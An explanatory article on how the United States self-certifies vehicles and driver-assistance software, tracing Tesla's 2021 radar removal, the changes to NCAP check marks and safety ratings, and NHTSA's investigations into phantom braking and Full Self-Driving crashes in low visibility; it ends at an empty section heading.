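# Does a changed sensor set need federal re-approval? How the United States certifies and tests driver-assistance software

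## How the United States certifies cars, and what counts as approval

Before a new car goes on sale in the United States, its manufacturer declares that the car meets the federal safety standards. No federal agency has to agree first. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the Department of Transportation that regulates vehicle safety, writes the standards, buys and tests some cars once they are on sale, and investigates when cars on the road appear dangerous. NHTSA (2020) wrote in a notice about certification that it "does not pre-approve vehicles, through testing or other means" before sale. This applies to the whole car, including the software and sensors that help a driver steer and brake.

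A changed sensor set needs no federal re-approval because the government never approved the original for safety. A manufacturer may remove a radar from a driver-assistance system, add a camera or rewrite the software that interprets the sensor data, and then sell the changed cars without seeking safety approval. The new cars must still meet every standard that applies to them, and the manufacturer must recall them if the change makes them unreasonably dangerous.

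Many other countries, including those in the European Union, use type approval (also called type certification), under which a public authority must approve the design of a vehicle or component before anyone may sell it. The manufacturer presents a representative example, the authority or a laboratory working for it checks the example against the rules, and the approval then covers every copy that matches the approved type. A manufacturer that changes the design therefore has to determine whether the approval still covers the car. The United States uses self-certification, so there is no such approval to reconsider. The manufacturer gathers whatever evidence it thinks sufficient, makes its own declaration, and is accountable for that declaration later. Americans who expect a re-approval may be thinking of aircraft or medicines, which federal agencies do approve before they reach the public.

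### What the Safety Act requires

Self-certification is based on the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act), which is now a chapter of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2023). Its stated purpose is to reduce traffic accidents and the resulting deaths and injuries, and the first means it lists is safety standards.

These are the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). NHTSA counted more than 60 of them in 2020. The Act defines a standard as a minimum for the performance of a vehicle or piece of equipment. Each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms, so that two laboratories testing the same car get the same result. FMVSS No. 208, on occupant protection, is typical. It limits the injury readings, such as chest compression, that a belted dummy may record in a crash at up to 35 mph. Some standards also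 require specific equipment, such as a foot-operated brake. A sensor therefore matters to compliance only where a standard requires the sensor itself or performance that depends on it, as the standards on rear-view cameras and automatic braking do.

The central prohibition, section 30112 of the U.S. Code, bars anyone from building for sale, selling, importing or putting into interstate commerce a vehicle made after a standard took effect unless the vehicle both complies with that standard and carries the manufacturer's certification. The exceptions include vehicles at least 25 years old, vehicles built and labeled only for export, and vehicles with a temporary exemption. A manufacturer may also test noncompliant vehicles on the road if it agrees not to sell them afterwards and was already selling certified vehicles in the United States when Congress added this exception in December 2015.

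The ban on selling noncompliant vehicles also ends at the first retail purchase, so a used car can change hands without new certification. When a manufacturer changes the software on a car that a customer already owns, the most relevant parts of the Act are the recall provisions and a separate section on making safety devices inoperative.

Under section 30115 of the U.S. Code, the manufacturer certifies a vehicle's compliance to the distributor or dealer at delivery and fixes a permanent label or tag to the vehicle. The section gives NHTSA no role in this process, including receiving or countersigning the certificate. The manufacturer may not issue the certificate if, "in exercising reasonable care", it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. Each vehicle is certified individually, so if a manufacturer changes a sensor halfway through a production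 run, it certifies the later cars as built, with their own labels.

NHTSA has long treated complying with the standards and taking reasonable care as separate obligations. A manufacturer that took reasonable care and still sold noncompliant cars may avoid civil penalties, but it has to stop selling the cars, tell the buyers and fix the fault at its own expense. How much care is reasonable depends partly on the manufacturer's resources, and NHTSA has said that it might not hold a small manufacturer to the standard of a large one.

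Sections 30118 to 30120 of the U.S. Code apply when a vehicle is found to have a noncompliance or a safety defect. A noncompliance is a failure to meet an FMVSS that applies to the vehicle. A safety defect is a flaw that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, whether or not any standard covers the part. Under section 30118, a manufacturer that decides in good faith that its vehicles have either one must notify the government, the owners and the dealers. NHTSA can also make the finding itself, exercising a power that the statute gives to the Secretary of Transportation. The agency first makes an initial decision, gives the manufacturer the information behind it and publishes a notice. It must then hear arguments from the manufacturer and any other interested person before it can make a final decision and order a recall. If NHTSA decides that the fault is inconsequential to safety, it must excuse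 a manufacturer that applies for relief.

Under Section 30119 of the U.S. Code, the notice to owners must clearly describe the fault, evaluate the risk, explain how to get the remedy, state that the remedy is free and give the earliest date it will be ready. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), a manufacturer has five working days to report a defect from the time it knew or should have known of it, and then 60 days to notify owners. If the parts are not ready by then, the manufacturer writes to owners twice.

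Section 30120 of the U.S. Code lets the manufacturer choose whether to repair a recalled vehicle, replace it or refund the price less depreciation. If the repair is still inadequate 60 days after the owner brought the car in, that counts on its face as a failure to repair within a reasonable time, and the manufacturer then owes a replacement or a refund. Owners have no right to a free remedy if the car's first buyer bought it more than 15 years before the recall notice. Dealers may advertise a new car that is under recall, but they may not deliver it until it is fixed.

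### How NHTSA checks a certificate

NHTSA buys vehicles from dealers and equipment from retailers, tests them against the standards and publishes the results, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. Independent laboratories run the tests under contract. NHTSA chooses which vehicles to test against which standards, so the government may never test a given model against a given standard.

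When a car fails a test, NHTSA usually asks the manufacturer for the basis of its certification and gives it a chance to rebut the result. The agency treats the failure as prima facie evidence of noncompliance, which is sufficient unless the manufacturer rebuts it. Most manufacturers then agree to a recall. If one refuses, NHTSA can formally request a recall and then start the statutory process for ordering it.

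Each FMVSS that sets a measurable performance comes with test conditions and procedures, and for a few years it was unclear who had to follow them. Google wrote to NHTSA to ask how the standards would apply to a car without a steering wheel or a brake pedal. In February 2016 NHTSA replied that it could not read a standard as allowing certification unless the agency had a test procedure, or some other means, to verify compliance. The federal test for FMVSS No. 126, on electronic stability control, uses a machine that turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern. A car with no steering wheel cannot take that test, so under the 2016 letter its manufacturer could not certify it, even if the car was stable. The manufacturer would have had to seek an exemption or wait for NHTSA to rewrite the procedure.

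In December 2020 NHTSA withdrew that part of the 2016 letter. It said that test procedures describe how the agency will measure a car, and that they do not require a manufacturer to run the same tests or to design a car on which the agency can run them. A manufacturer may rely on simulation, engineering analysis or its own tests, as long as it takes reasonable care and the car meets the standard. NHTSA described this as a return to a position dating to the early 1970s, and said the 2016 letter had departed from that position without acknowledgment. It also objected that requiring every car to be able to undergo a test procedure creates a hidden design rule, which it thought "stifles innovation" without any safety justification.

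A manufacturer cannot, however, use simulation in place of equipment that the standard itself requires. NHTSA's example was FMVSS No. 135, which requires a foot control for the brakes, so a manufacturer cannot certify a car without a brake pedal. That example may soon be out of date, because the Department of Transportation proposed in June 2026 to drop the requirement for vehicles built exclusively for autonomous driving (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*).

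The 2020 position has a drawback, which NHTSA partly conceded. If the agency cannot run its test on an unusual car, it can run part of the test, repeat the manufacturer's test, or review the manufacturer's documents for a flaw in the method. All of these are weaker than an independent measurement. This is rarely a problem for cars with a steering wheel and pedals, because NHTSA can test them in the ordinary way. The notice confirms that manufacturers of these cars can choose how to establish compliance. A company that replaces one sensor with another does not have to rerun a federal test on the new version if it has some other reasonable basis for believing that the car complies, but it takes the risk that NHTSA will later buy one and find that it does not.

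### Driver assistance, automated driving and the missing standard

Engineers sort driving systems by how much of the work a person still does. The scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and NHTSA uses it as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, goes through the levels with examples:

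- Level 0 covers warnings and momentary help, such as automatic emergency braking.
- Level 1 gives sustained help with one task. Lane centering steers; adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead.
- Level 2 combines the two. The car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises at all times.
- Level 3 needs no supervision under set conditions, but the driver must take over when the system reaches its limits.
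- Level 4 needs no human driver within its limits. Robotaxis in several American cities work at this level.
- Level 5 would drive anywhere. Nobody sells such a vehicle.

For regulators, the important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. NHTSA adopted SAE's definition of an automated driving system (ADS): the hardware and software that together can perform "the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis". Levels 3 to 5 meet this definition, and everything below is driver assistance. The definition does not depend on the car's sensors or the product's name. A car that uses only cameras and a car that also has radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) are both at Level 2 if the driver has to watch the road. A system sold as self-driving is also Level 2 if the owner must supervise it constantly.

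No FMVSS specifically governs lane centering or supervised self-driving. A Level 2 car must meet the ordinary standards, such as those for brakes and crash protection, but none of them specifies how well the car must hold its lane, detect a stopped truck on the highway or make sure that the driver is paying attention. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service found that there was no standardized way to evaluate the safety of Levels 2 to 4, and that universities, research institutes and developers had not agreed on a method. It described the certification of Level 0 and Level 1 technologies as standardized. That description fits automatic braking better than lane centering, which has no numbered standard.

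NHTSA's rulemaking in 2026 has mostly aimed to adapt old rules to cars that have no driver. In March, the agency proposed changes to the standard on transmissions and shift positions in *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026). Carter's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (2026) reported that in October the agency proposed new equipment specifications, including cyan lights, for vehicles that only an ADS can drive. NHTSA had already acknowledged in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) that its notices until then had dealt more with vehicle design than with ADS performance.

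Performance rules for autonomous vehicles may be coming. The administration was working on requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), and NHTSA plans to ask the public how it should assess the safety of an ADS. Both efforts concern vehicles that drive themselves, so they would not cover a Level 2 system, which a human supervises.

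### Four questions that people run together

Government "approval" of a driver-assistance system can mean any of four things, and a car can do well on one and badly on another.

The manufacturer certifies that its car meets every applicable federal standard, and NHTSA may check. Even if the certification is accurate, a buyer learns almost nothing from it about how well the car's Level 2 system steers.

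The federal government's New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) awards stars for crash protection and rollover resistance and identifies vehicles whose driver-assistance features pass its tests. NHTSA describes the program as comparative information for buyers. It is separate from legal compliance, and a car without a rating is still legal to sell.

Whether a car is legally defective depends on risk, and the standards serve only as evidence. NHTSA gave the example of FMVSS No. 214, the side-impact standard, which limits a measure of head injury to 1,000 in a test against a pole. If the dummy records 850, NHTSA cannot call the protection system defective based on that number, because the agency has already declared 1,000 to be good enough. It could still find a defect if the system wore out early or failed occasionally. Signs that a car would fail to meet a standard's threshold can also help to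 prove a defect, even where NHTSA is unable to run the official test.

Lane centering has no pass-fail threshold that a manufacturer or NHTSA could cite. The agency must use crashes, complaints and engineering evidence to show that the risk is unreasonable. This is NHTSA's main power over most of what a Level 2 system does, and the agency uses it only once there is evidence of a problem.

The states largely decide whether a car may operate without a driver. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, NHTSA's voluntary guidance for developers and states, makes the agency responsible for regulating the design and performance of vehicles and leaves the regulation of human drivers and vehicle operation to the states. A federal certificate therefore does not license a robotaxi service. A vehicle without the controls that a federal standard requires also needs a federal exemption.

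### How a defect investigation runs

Most recalls don't involve a formal investigation. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes*, the agency's Office of Defects Investigation oversaw 966 recalls in 2019, covering 38.6 million vehicles and 14.4 million pieces of equipment, compared with 88 formal investigations. NHTSA says this is because manufacturers often decide to recall after informal talks with its staff.

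Owners sent 75,267 complaints that year, and manufacturers must regularly report deaths, injuries, warranty claims and field reports that may point to a defect. Staff screen this material and plot each suspected problem on a matrix by severity and frequency. Severity depends on how bad the injuries could be and whether a driver would notice the fault in time. In NHTSA's published sample matrix, a fault that can kill with little or no warning is marked red from the second-lowest of five frequency levels, while one that causes only minor injuries is never marked red. A driver-assistance system that fails to see an obstacle without warning the driver would presumably rank near the top for severity.

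A formal investigation normally opens with a preliminary evaluation. The investigator publishes a short statement of the problem and asks the manufacturer, in an information request, for technical documents and for the complaints, claims and crashes the manufacturer knows about. A manufacturer that refuses to answer faces penalties under the U.S. Code of up to $21,000 a day, to a maximum of $105 million for a related series of violations, before adjustment for inflation.

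If the answers leave the matter open, the office moves to an engineering analysis. Besides studying documents, investigators may then test vehicles at the agency's research center, commission surveys, and ask rival manufacturers for information to see whether their cars behave better. Either stage can end in a recall or in a statement closing the case because the evidence does not show a defect. If the evidence shows a defect and the manufacturer will not act, NHTSA may convene a panel of its experts and then send a recall request letter. If the manufacturer still refuses, the agency can make an initial decision, hold a hearing, and issue an order under section 30118, and the Department of Justice can finally sue. Few cases get that far because manufacturers usually file a recall while the investigation is still open.

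Anyone can petition NHTSA to open a defect investigation. The agency can also open a recall query to check whether an earlier recall gave owners proper notice and an adequate remedy.

According to its current page, NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation or a recall query within eight months and an engineering analysis within 18. The goal for the first stage used to be 120 days, according to Motor1's *Feds Fault NHTSA on Deadline Failures*, which describes an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The auditors sampled investigations from 2018 to 2021 and found that NHTSA routinely failed to complete them in a timely manner. Even if NHTSA meets its present targets, a case that goes through both stages can last 26 months, during which a manufacturer is free to change the sensors on new cars and the software on old ones more than once.

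## Tesla removes the radar in 2021: sold first, tested by the government later

Starting with cars built on April 27, 2021, Tesla left the forward-facing radar out of the Model 3 and Model Y for the North American market, so the software had to judge the road ahead from camera images. Tesla announced this camera-based system, called Tesla Vision, on its website on May 25, the same month that deliveries began, according to the electric-car news site Electrek. The next day, NHTSA said that Tesla had briefed it on the change, Shepardson reported for Reuters. Tesla needed no reply from the agency before it delivered the cars, because it certifies them itself.

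The Model S, the Model X and cars for other markets kept their radar at first. Tesla said it was starting with its higher-volume models, according to GearBrain's *Why Tesla is now shipping cars without radar sensors for Autopilot*. Tesla dropped radar from the North American Model S and Model X in February 2022, Motor Authority reported. Its 2023 service bulletin, *Disable Front Radar Sensor*, covered switching off the radar in Model S cars already on the road.

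Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company removed the radar because the cameras had become so good that radar was making the combined signal worse. Gilboy (2021), in *NHTSA Downgrades Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Ratings After Tesla Removes Radar Sensors*, cited the trade paper Digitimes, whose industry sources blamed the global chip shortage. NHTSA did not need to decide which explanation was right.

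Tesla delivered the first cars without radar with some features restricted. Green Car Reports wrote that Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, worked only up to 75 mph and with a longer minimum following distance. The cars might also arrive without Smart Summon, which drives a parked car to its owner, or Emergency Lane Departure Avoidance, which steers a drifting car back into its lane. Tesla promised to restore the missing functions through over-the-air updates in the following weeks. When the cars went on sale, no independent body had tested their collision warnings or automatic braking.

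NHTSA responded on its ratings website. For Model 3 and Model Y cars built on or after April 27, it removed the check marks for four features that it recommends to buyers:

- Forward collision warning alerts the driver to an impending crash with a vehicle ahead.
- Lane departure warning alerts the driver when the car drifts over a lane marking without a turn signal.
- Crash imminent braking applies the brakes when the driver has not reacted.
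- Dynamic brake support adds braking force when the driver brakes too weakly.

The last two together make up automatic emergency braking. Both models kept their five stars for crash protection and rollover resistance, Claims Journal reported.

### What the missing check marks meant

Many people took the missing marks to mean that the cars no longer had the features. Gilboy said the newer cars lacked the four functions, and Jake Fisher, who runs the test center at the magazine Consumer Reports, said carmakers rarely remove safety features in the middle of a production run.

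Musk told Electrek that Tesla's engineers had just confirmed the features were active in all new cars, including those without radar. Some owners who had just collected camera-only cars said the same. NHTSA had stated that its check marks apply only to the production range of the vehicles tested. A blank on the website therefore meant NHTSA had no passing result on file for the version built after April 27.

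The cars also remained legally certified, because no federal standard in 2021 required any of the four features. NHTSA did not adopt one for automatic emergency braking until May 2024. Tesla could have truthfully certified and sold the cars with all four features switched off.

There was some reason to be wary of Tesla's account, though. Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 Regains CR Top Pick Status and IIHS Safety Award* reports that the magazine asked Tesla whether it had delivered any cars without working collision warning or automatic braking, and Tesla did not answer. Tesla had also sold some Model X cars in 2016 without active automatic braking and taken six months to supply it by software update. In 2018, another update left some owners without automatic braking for more than a day. Emergency Lane Departure Avoidance, which Tesla itself listed as possibly inactive, is also a safety feature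 in the ordinary sense, although NHTSA had no check mark for it.

### How a car earns a check mark

The check marks come from NCAP, the consumer ratings program that NHTSA has run since 1978. The program rates crash protection in stars, but a driver-assistance feature only passes or fails. NHTSA sets the criteria above the legal minimum to give manufacturers something to advertise, according to its *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025). Forward collision warning and lane departure warning joined the program for model year 2011, and the two braking functions for model year 2018.

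Much of the evidence comes from the manufacturers. NHTSA's *Request Letter* for model year 2021 asked them to complete a spreadsheet showing which models had each of the four features, as standard or optional equipment, and to supply data showing that the feature met the criteria. A model with adequate data received the check mark. NHTSA also has laboratories test some cars. It announced that for model year 2021 it had chosen 45 vehicles, plus a 2020 Model Y, for crash tests and another 19 for driver-assistance tests. With so few cars chosen for driver-assistance tests, many check marks must rest on the manufacturer's own data.

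The instructions in the same letter help explain why Tesla kept its star ratings but lost its check marks. NHTSA generally applies a crash rating to every trim line of a model and can carry it over from one model year to the next. It does not assume that driver-assistance results carry over in the same way, and it asks manufacturers to identify any versions with different features or sensor systems. Removing a radar doesn't change the crash structure, but it does change the equipment used for collision warning and automatic braking. NHTSA recorded the difference by listing the 2021 Model 3 and Model Y separately as "Earlier Release" and "Later Release", with April 27 as the dividing date.

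Musk told Electrek that NHTSA automatically removes the check mark from cars with new hardware until it has retested them, and that the retest would happen the following week. But NHTSA told Consumer Reports that it shows a feature as available either after verifying the technology itself or after the manufacturer reports that it meets the criteria, so Tesla could apparently have recovered the marks by submitting its own results. Consumer Reports asked Tesla what the company had given NHTSA and received no answer. On June 29, about a month after Musk's prediction, NHTSA's website listed lane departure warning as standard on the later Model 3 but still showed the other three features as unavailable.

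NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) describes the lane departure test used in 2021. A test driver takes the car to 45 mph along a straight lane and lets it drift toward the line at half a meter per second without signaling. The alert must not sound while the car is more than 75 centimeters inside the line, and it must sound before the car is 30 centimeters over. The driver repeats this five times to each side for each of three kinds of lane marking. To pass, the system must succeed in at least three of five runs in every combination and in at least 20 of the 30 runs overall, so a car could warn the driver too late in a third of the runs and still pass.

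Passing is also weak evidence of how many crashes a feature prevents. In the same notice, NHTSA reviewed studies of lane departure warning on real roads. IIHS, an insurance industry group that rates cars, found 11 percent fewer crashes of the relevant types, while University of Michigan researchers found a 3 percent reduction in General Motors cars, too small to distinguish from chance. This is partly because drivers dislike the alerts, and another Michigan study found the system switched off half the time. Forward collision warning has at least become common. About 6 percent of vehicles had a version that met the criteria when NHTSA added it in 2011, and 92 percent did by 2023. NHTSA credits the check marks with encouraging this.

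### How the private ratings came back

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and Consumer Reports responded to NHTSA's blank entries within a day or so. IIHS withdrew its highest award, Top Safety Pick+, from Model 3 cars built without radar but kept it for those with radar. Consumer Reports removed the Model 3 from its Top Picks and cut the car's overall score from 78 to 75. A Top Pick must have collision warning and automatic braking with pedestrian detection as standard, and the magazine relies on NHTSA and IIHS ratings to check this.

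Electrek accused both organizations of downgrading cars on an assumption. They did rely on one, since neither had evidence that the features were gone, but neither had evidence that the features worked, either. In *Consumer Reports yanks safety ratings from some Tesla models* (Krisher, 2021), David Friedman of Consumer Reports said that a driver who wrongly believes a car has a safety feature faces a different level of risk. Keeping the awards would have meant endorsing a system that neither organization had seen tested.

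In June, IIHS drove a camera-only Model 3 toward a vehicle target and a pedestrian target to see whether the car would avoid the collision or reduce its severity. The car earned the top rating, "superior", in the vehicle test and the second-highest, "advanced", in the pedestrian test. A Model 3 with radar had earned the same ratings, and David Aylor, who managed the institute's active safety testing, said the two systems seemed to perform similarly.

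| Rating for the camera-only Model 3 | Removed | Position on June 29, 2021 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA check mark for lane departure warning | May 26 | Restored | NHTSA verification or a report from Tesla |
| NHTSA check marks for collision warning and the two braking functions | May 26 | Still missing | None accepted yet |
| IIHS Top Safety Pick+ | May 27 | Restored | IIHS tests in June |
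| Consumer Reports Top Pick | May 27 | Restored | The same IIHS tests |

The June result is good evidence that removing the radar did not ruin automatic braking on the Model 3. It is weaker evidence about the cars customers collected in May, which may have been running earlier software. It also covers only two kinds of emergency on a test track, so it doesn't show how the camera-only system behaved in highway traffic or how often it braked when there was no hazard.

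In June, according to Electrek (2021), Musk said that Tesla wanted the top score in every test. He expected IIHS to retest the camera-only Model 3 in about a month with improved software, which Tesla would then send to all cars with its newer computer. IIHS (2021) reported that by December the car had risen to "superior" in the pedestrian test after a software update. IIHS's *2021 Tesla Model 3* page still lists cars built before May 2021 as "advanced". If Tesla did send the improved software to those older cars, their rating does not reflect it.

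IIHS had not finished rating the Model Y when Tesla removed the radar. It later evaluated the camera-only version, which won Top Safety Pick+ in December. The award on IIHS's *2021 Tesla Model Y* page applies only to vehicles built after April 2021. The 2021 Model Ys with radar therefore don't have the award, even though IIHS never found them to be worse.

In 2022, Tesla also stopped fitting new cars with ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances by sound. Some parking modes were again unavailable at first, according to a headline in The Drive. None of NCAP's four check marks covered parking, so a car could lose those modes without failing any of the program's driver-assistance tests.

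### Stricter tests and the 2026 Model Y

In December 2024 NHTSA decided to add four features to NCAP. Blind spot warning alerts the driver to a vehicle alongside, and blind spot intervention steers or brakes to keep the car from moving into it. The other two are automatic braking for pedestrians and lane keeping assistance, which briefly steers or brakes when the car is about to drift out of its lane. The agency also made the existing braking tests much harder.

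A car must pass 19 test conditions to earn credit for crash imminent braking under the new procedure. In 18 of them, it approaches a stationary, slow-moving or braking vehicle at 25 to 50 mph. The laboratory runs each condition once, starting with the slowest. If the car touches the target at any point, testing stops and the car fails the whole automatic braking assessment. In the remaining condition, the car meets a harmless situation at 50 mph and must not brake hard. Dynamic brake support has 17 conditions of its own, at up to 62 mph, in which a robot presses the brake pedal about a second after the warning.

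The pedestrian test has 36 conditions in daylight and 34 in the dark, and a car earns credit for either lighting only if it avoids the mannequin in every condition for that lighting. Many manufacturers objected. Toyota, Honda and others wanted credit for cars that slow substantially before impact, since a slower impact does less harm. Tesla and IIHS also worried that manufacturers would make their systems brake too readily to pass. NHTSA replied that a no-contact rule is easy for buyers to understand, and that complete avoidance is the only sure way to prevent a death or serious injury. It had found that some models avoided the mannequin in most conditions without drawing more complaints of false braking than other cars. But no vehicle in its research on model years 2021 and 2022 had passed every condition in both daylight and darkness.

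NHTSA planned to introduce the new tests for model year 2026. In April 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents manufacturers and suppliers, asked for a delay of at least a year, arguing among other things that its members had too little time to redesign cars and buy test equipment. NHTSA postponed the changes to model year 2027. It offered early credit to any 2026 model whose manufacturer attested that it passed one of the new driver-assistance tests.

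NCAP's closest equivalent to a rule on software changes is in its attestation arrangement. A manufacturer may carry an attestation over from model year 2026 to 2027 only if no hardware or software change has altered how the system performs in the updated tests. Changing a sensor or rewriting the code does not void the credit by itself. Because the manufacturer makes the attestation, it must initially judge whether the result would still be the same.

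That rule applies at the change of model year. The 2025 notice contains no procedure for an over-the-air update that changes a tested feature mid-year or in cars already sold. When Tesla removed the radar in 2021, NHTSA could divide the model at a production date. A software update can reach cars from several model years overnight, so no production date separates the cars that have it from those that don't. An owner who looks up a check mark two years after buying the car learns how the feature performed with the software that the laboratory or manufacturer tested.

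In May 2026 NHTSA announced that the Model Y was the first vehicle to pass the four added tests. It had also passed the four original ones, including the three for which the camera-only Model 3 still lacked check marks in June 2021. The result covers only 2026 Model Ys built on or after November 12, 2025, which NHTSA calls the "later release". The agency did not explain the cutoff date. 2026 Model Ys built earlier are equally legal to sell and may brake just as well.

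Electrek's *Tesla Model Y first to pass NHTSA's new ADAS tests* played down the achievement. The site pointed out that dozens of models from other manufacturers have the same features, and that most companies had not submitted cars because of the postponement. Timing therefore explains much of why Tesla was first. Calling the tests basic is less convincing, because although many cars can brake for a pedestrian, none of the cars in NHTSA's earlier research avoided the mannequin in every condition.

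In its announcement, NHTSA did not specify whether a government laboratory ran the tests or the agency accepted an attestation from Tesla, as its policy for 2026 models allowed. The announcement also does not distinguish between daylight and darkness in the pedestrian test. It lists the two vehicle-braking functions among the "original" criteria and does not mention a pass in the tougher version of those tests.

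None of the eight tests covers Full Self-Driving, the Level 2 system that Tesla sells for supervised driving on city streets and highways. The Next Web (2026) noted that NHTSA announced the Model Y's result within weeks of a step in its investigation into a possible safety defect in that software.

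## Two defect investigations into camera-only driver assistance

NHTSA's ratings tests cover a few staged emergencies, while a defect investigation can cover anything a driver-assistance system does on a public road. Since Tesla removed the radar, the agency has opened two investigations relevant to the change. The first concerns owners' complaints that their cars braked for no reason. The second concerns crashes in which Full Self-Driving (FSD) did not warn the driver in time that conditions such as glare or dust had impaired its cameras. Reducing one fault can increase the other, because software that dismisses more doubtful images will brake needlessly less often but is more likely to miss a real obstacle.

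### Braking with nothing ahead

Complaints to NHTSA about sudden slowing began to build up in November 2021, about six months after Tesla delivered its first Model 3 and Model Y cars without radar. Owners and the press called the problem phantom braking. The agency had 99 complaints by the end of the year and 314 by February 16, 2022, when it opened preliminary evaluation PE22002. The case covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022.

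The complaints were similar. With adaptive cruise control on at highway speed, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many owners said this happened on fast roads in sunshine, with shadows on the surface. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop or leave their lanes. The braking described ranges from gentle, at 10 mph lost over three seconds, to about as hard as tires allow on a dry road, at 20 mph lost in one second.

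To find out which was more typical, NHTSA sent Tesla a second set of questions, *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024). It asked for the peak deceleration, average deceleration and duration of 148 recorded slowdowns already identified as false positives, and for the hardware and software versions in each car at the time of each complaint. For comparison, it also requested data on Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2023 and 2024. That data could show whether the problem had faded in newer cars, but not what difference radar made, because Tesla had stopped fitting radar to both models before it built those cars.

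NHTSA closed the case on June 29, 2026. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the agency's closing summary, lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla. Removing duplicates left 25,900 reports, or about one for every 27 cars. NHTSA identified no crashes, injuries or deaths.

In the summary's only sentence on the sensor change, NHTSA wrote that Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with the transition" from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA did not describe the behavior or say how closely it matched the transition. It also published no comparison of complaint rates for cars with and without radar, both of which were in the 2021 model year.

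A match in timing is weak evidence here, partly because publicity also affected the number of complaints. NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with an earlier Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. An owner who reads that the government is investigating phantom braking may decide to report an earlier episode.

In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates aimed at unexpected slowing. Reports of the problem later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The cars still had no radar, so if the drop in reports reflects less unexpected braking, Tesla largely fixed the problem with software. But some owners may have got used to the braking and stopped reporting it. NHTSA mentioned the updates and the decline but did not say that the updates caused it.

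NHTSA closed the case because it considered the hazard limited. The cars had stayed in their lanes, and the slowing had not shortened the gap to following traffic enough to cause a collision. The agency also set aside automatic emergency braking as a separate system, which runs whether or not cruise control is on and sounds a warning when it intervenes. Its 2024 questions had also covered false collision alerts and unnecessary emergency braking, but the closing summary contains no separate finding on either.

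NHTSA closed the case without a recall, but said that closing it was not a finding that the cars had no defect and kept the right to act later. The preliminary evaluation had lasted more than four years, compared with the agency's current target of eight months. Tesla legally sold camera-only cars throughout that time.

### How the car should notice that it cannot see

A camera pointed at a low sun or into a dust cloud still produces an image, but the image may not show the truck ahead. The software therefore must detect when the image is too poor to drive by. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system when it began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, and sent it to new and existing cars by software update.

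In its questions to Tesla, NHTSA breaks the process into stages. First, something such as fog comes into view. The software estimates how likely it is that visibility has degraded and issues an alert if the estimate passes a set threshold. The system then either keeps driving or hands control to the driver, perhaps slowing the car first. Every stage takes time, and the driver must have enough left to look up, understand the situation and brake. A car at 65 mph covers about 95 feet each second.

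The investigation concerns reduced visibility that the car cannot correct, so the agency doesn't count every kind of bad weather. Wipers can clear ordinary rain, headlights deal with darkness, and a camera can sometimes adjust its exposure to a bright light.

If Tesla sets the threshold too low, the car warns or slows down for harmless haze and drivers complain, but if the threshold is too high, the warning comes late or never. NHTSA has asked Tesla to list every public FSD update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the braking they caused, and to describe any resulting increase in missed detections. NHTSA has not said that any update caused such an increase.

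### The nine crashes

NHTSA opened its second investigation, PE24031, on October 17, 2024, based on four crash reports. By March 18, 2026, it had counted nine crashes. It learned of seven from mandatory crash reports or the press and two from Tesla. The crashes killed one person and injured another.

In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

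The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, and Tesla submitted its report to NHTSA seven months later, on June 27, 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. When NHTSA finished the first stage of its investigation almost two years later, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. An authority that had to approve the update before release would have had both facts on file.

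Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it at the time. It did not expect the update to have changed the other six. There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labeling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period.

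On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening summary, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends the investigation from about 2.4 million vehicles to 3.2 million, including cars from model year 2026. NHTSA's concern now covers the detection system both as first deployed and as Tesla later updated it. The agency also planned to analyze six more recent incidents that might be related.

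During the first stage, NHTSA had also asked Tesla about its planned robotaxis in *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), sent the month before Tesla planned to begin driverless rides in Austin. The agency requested the number and position of every sensor the robotaxis would use to perceive the road. It also asked how Tesla would keep passengers safe in glare, fog, dust, rain or snow, and whether the answer changed if the weather turned bad during a ride. Tesla had until June 19, 2025, to reply. The request did not require Tesla to delay the launch until NHTSA was satisfied.

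### The crash-reporting order

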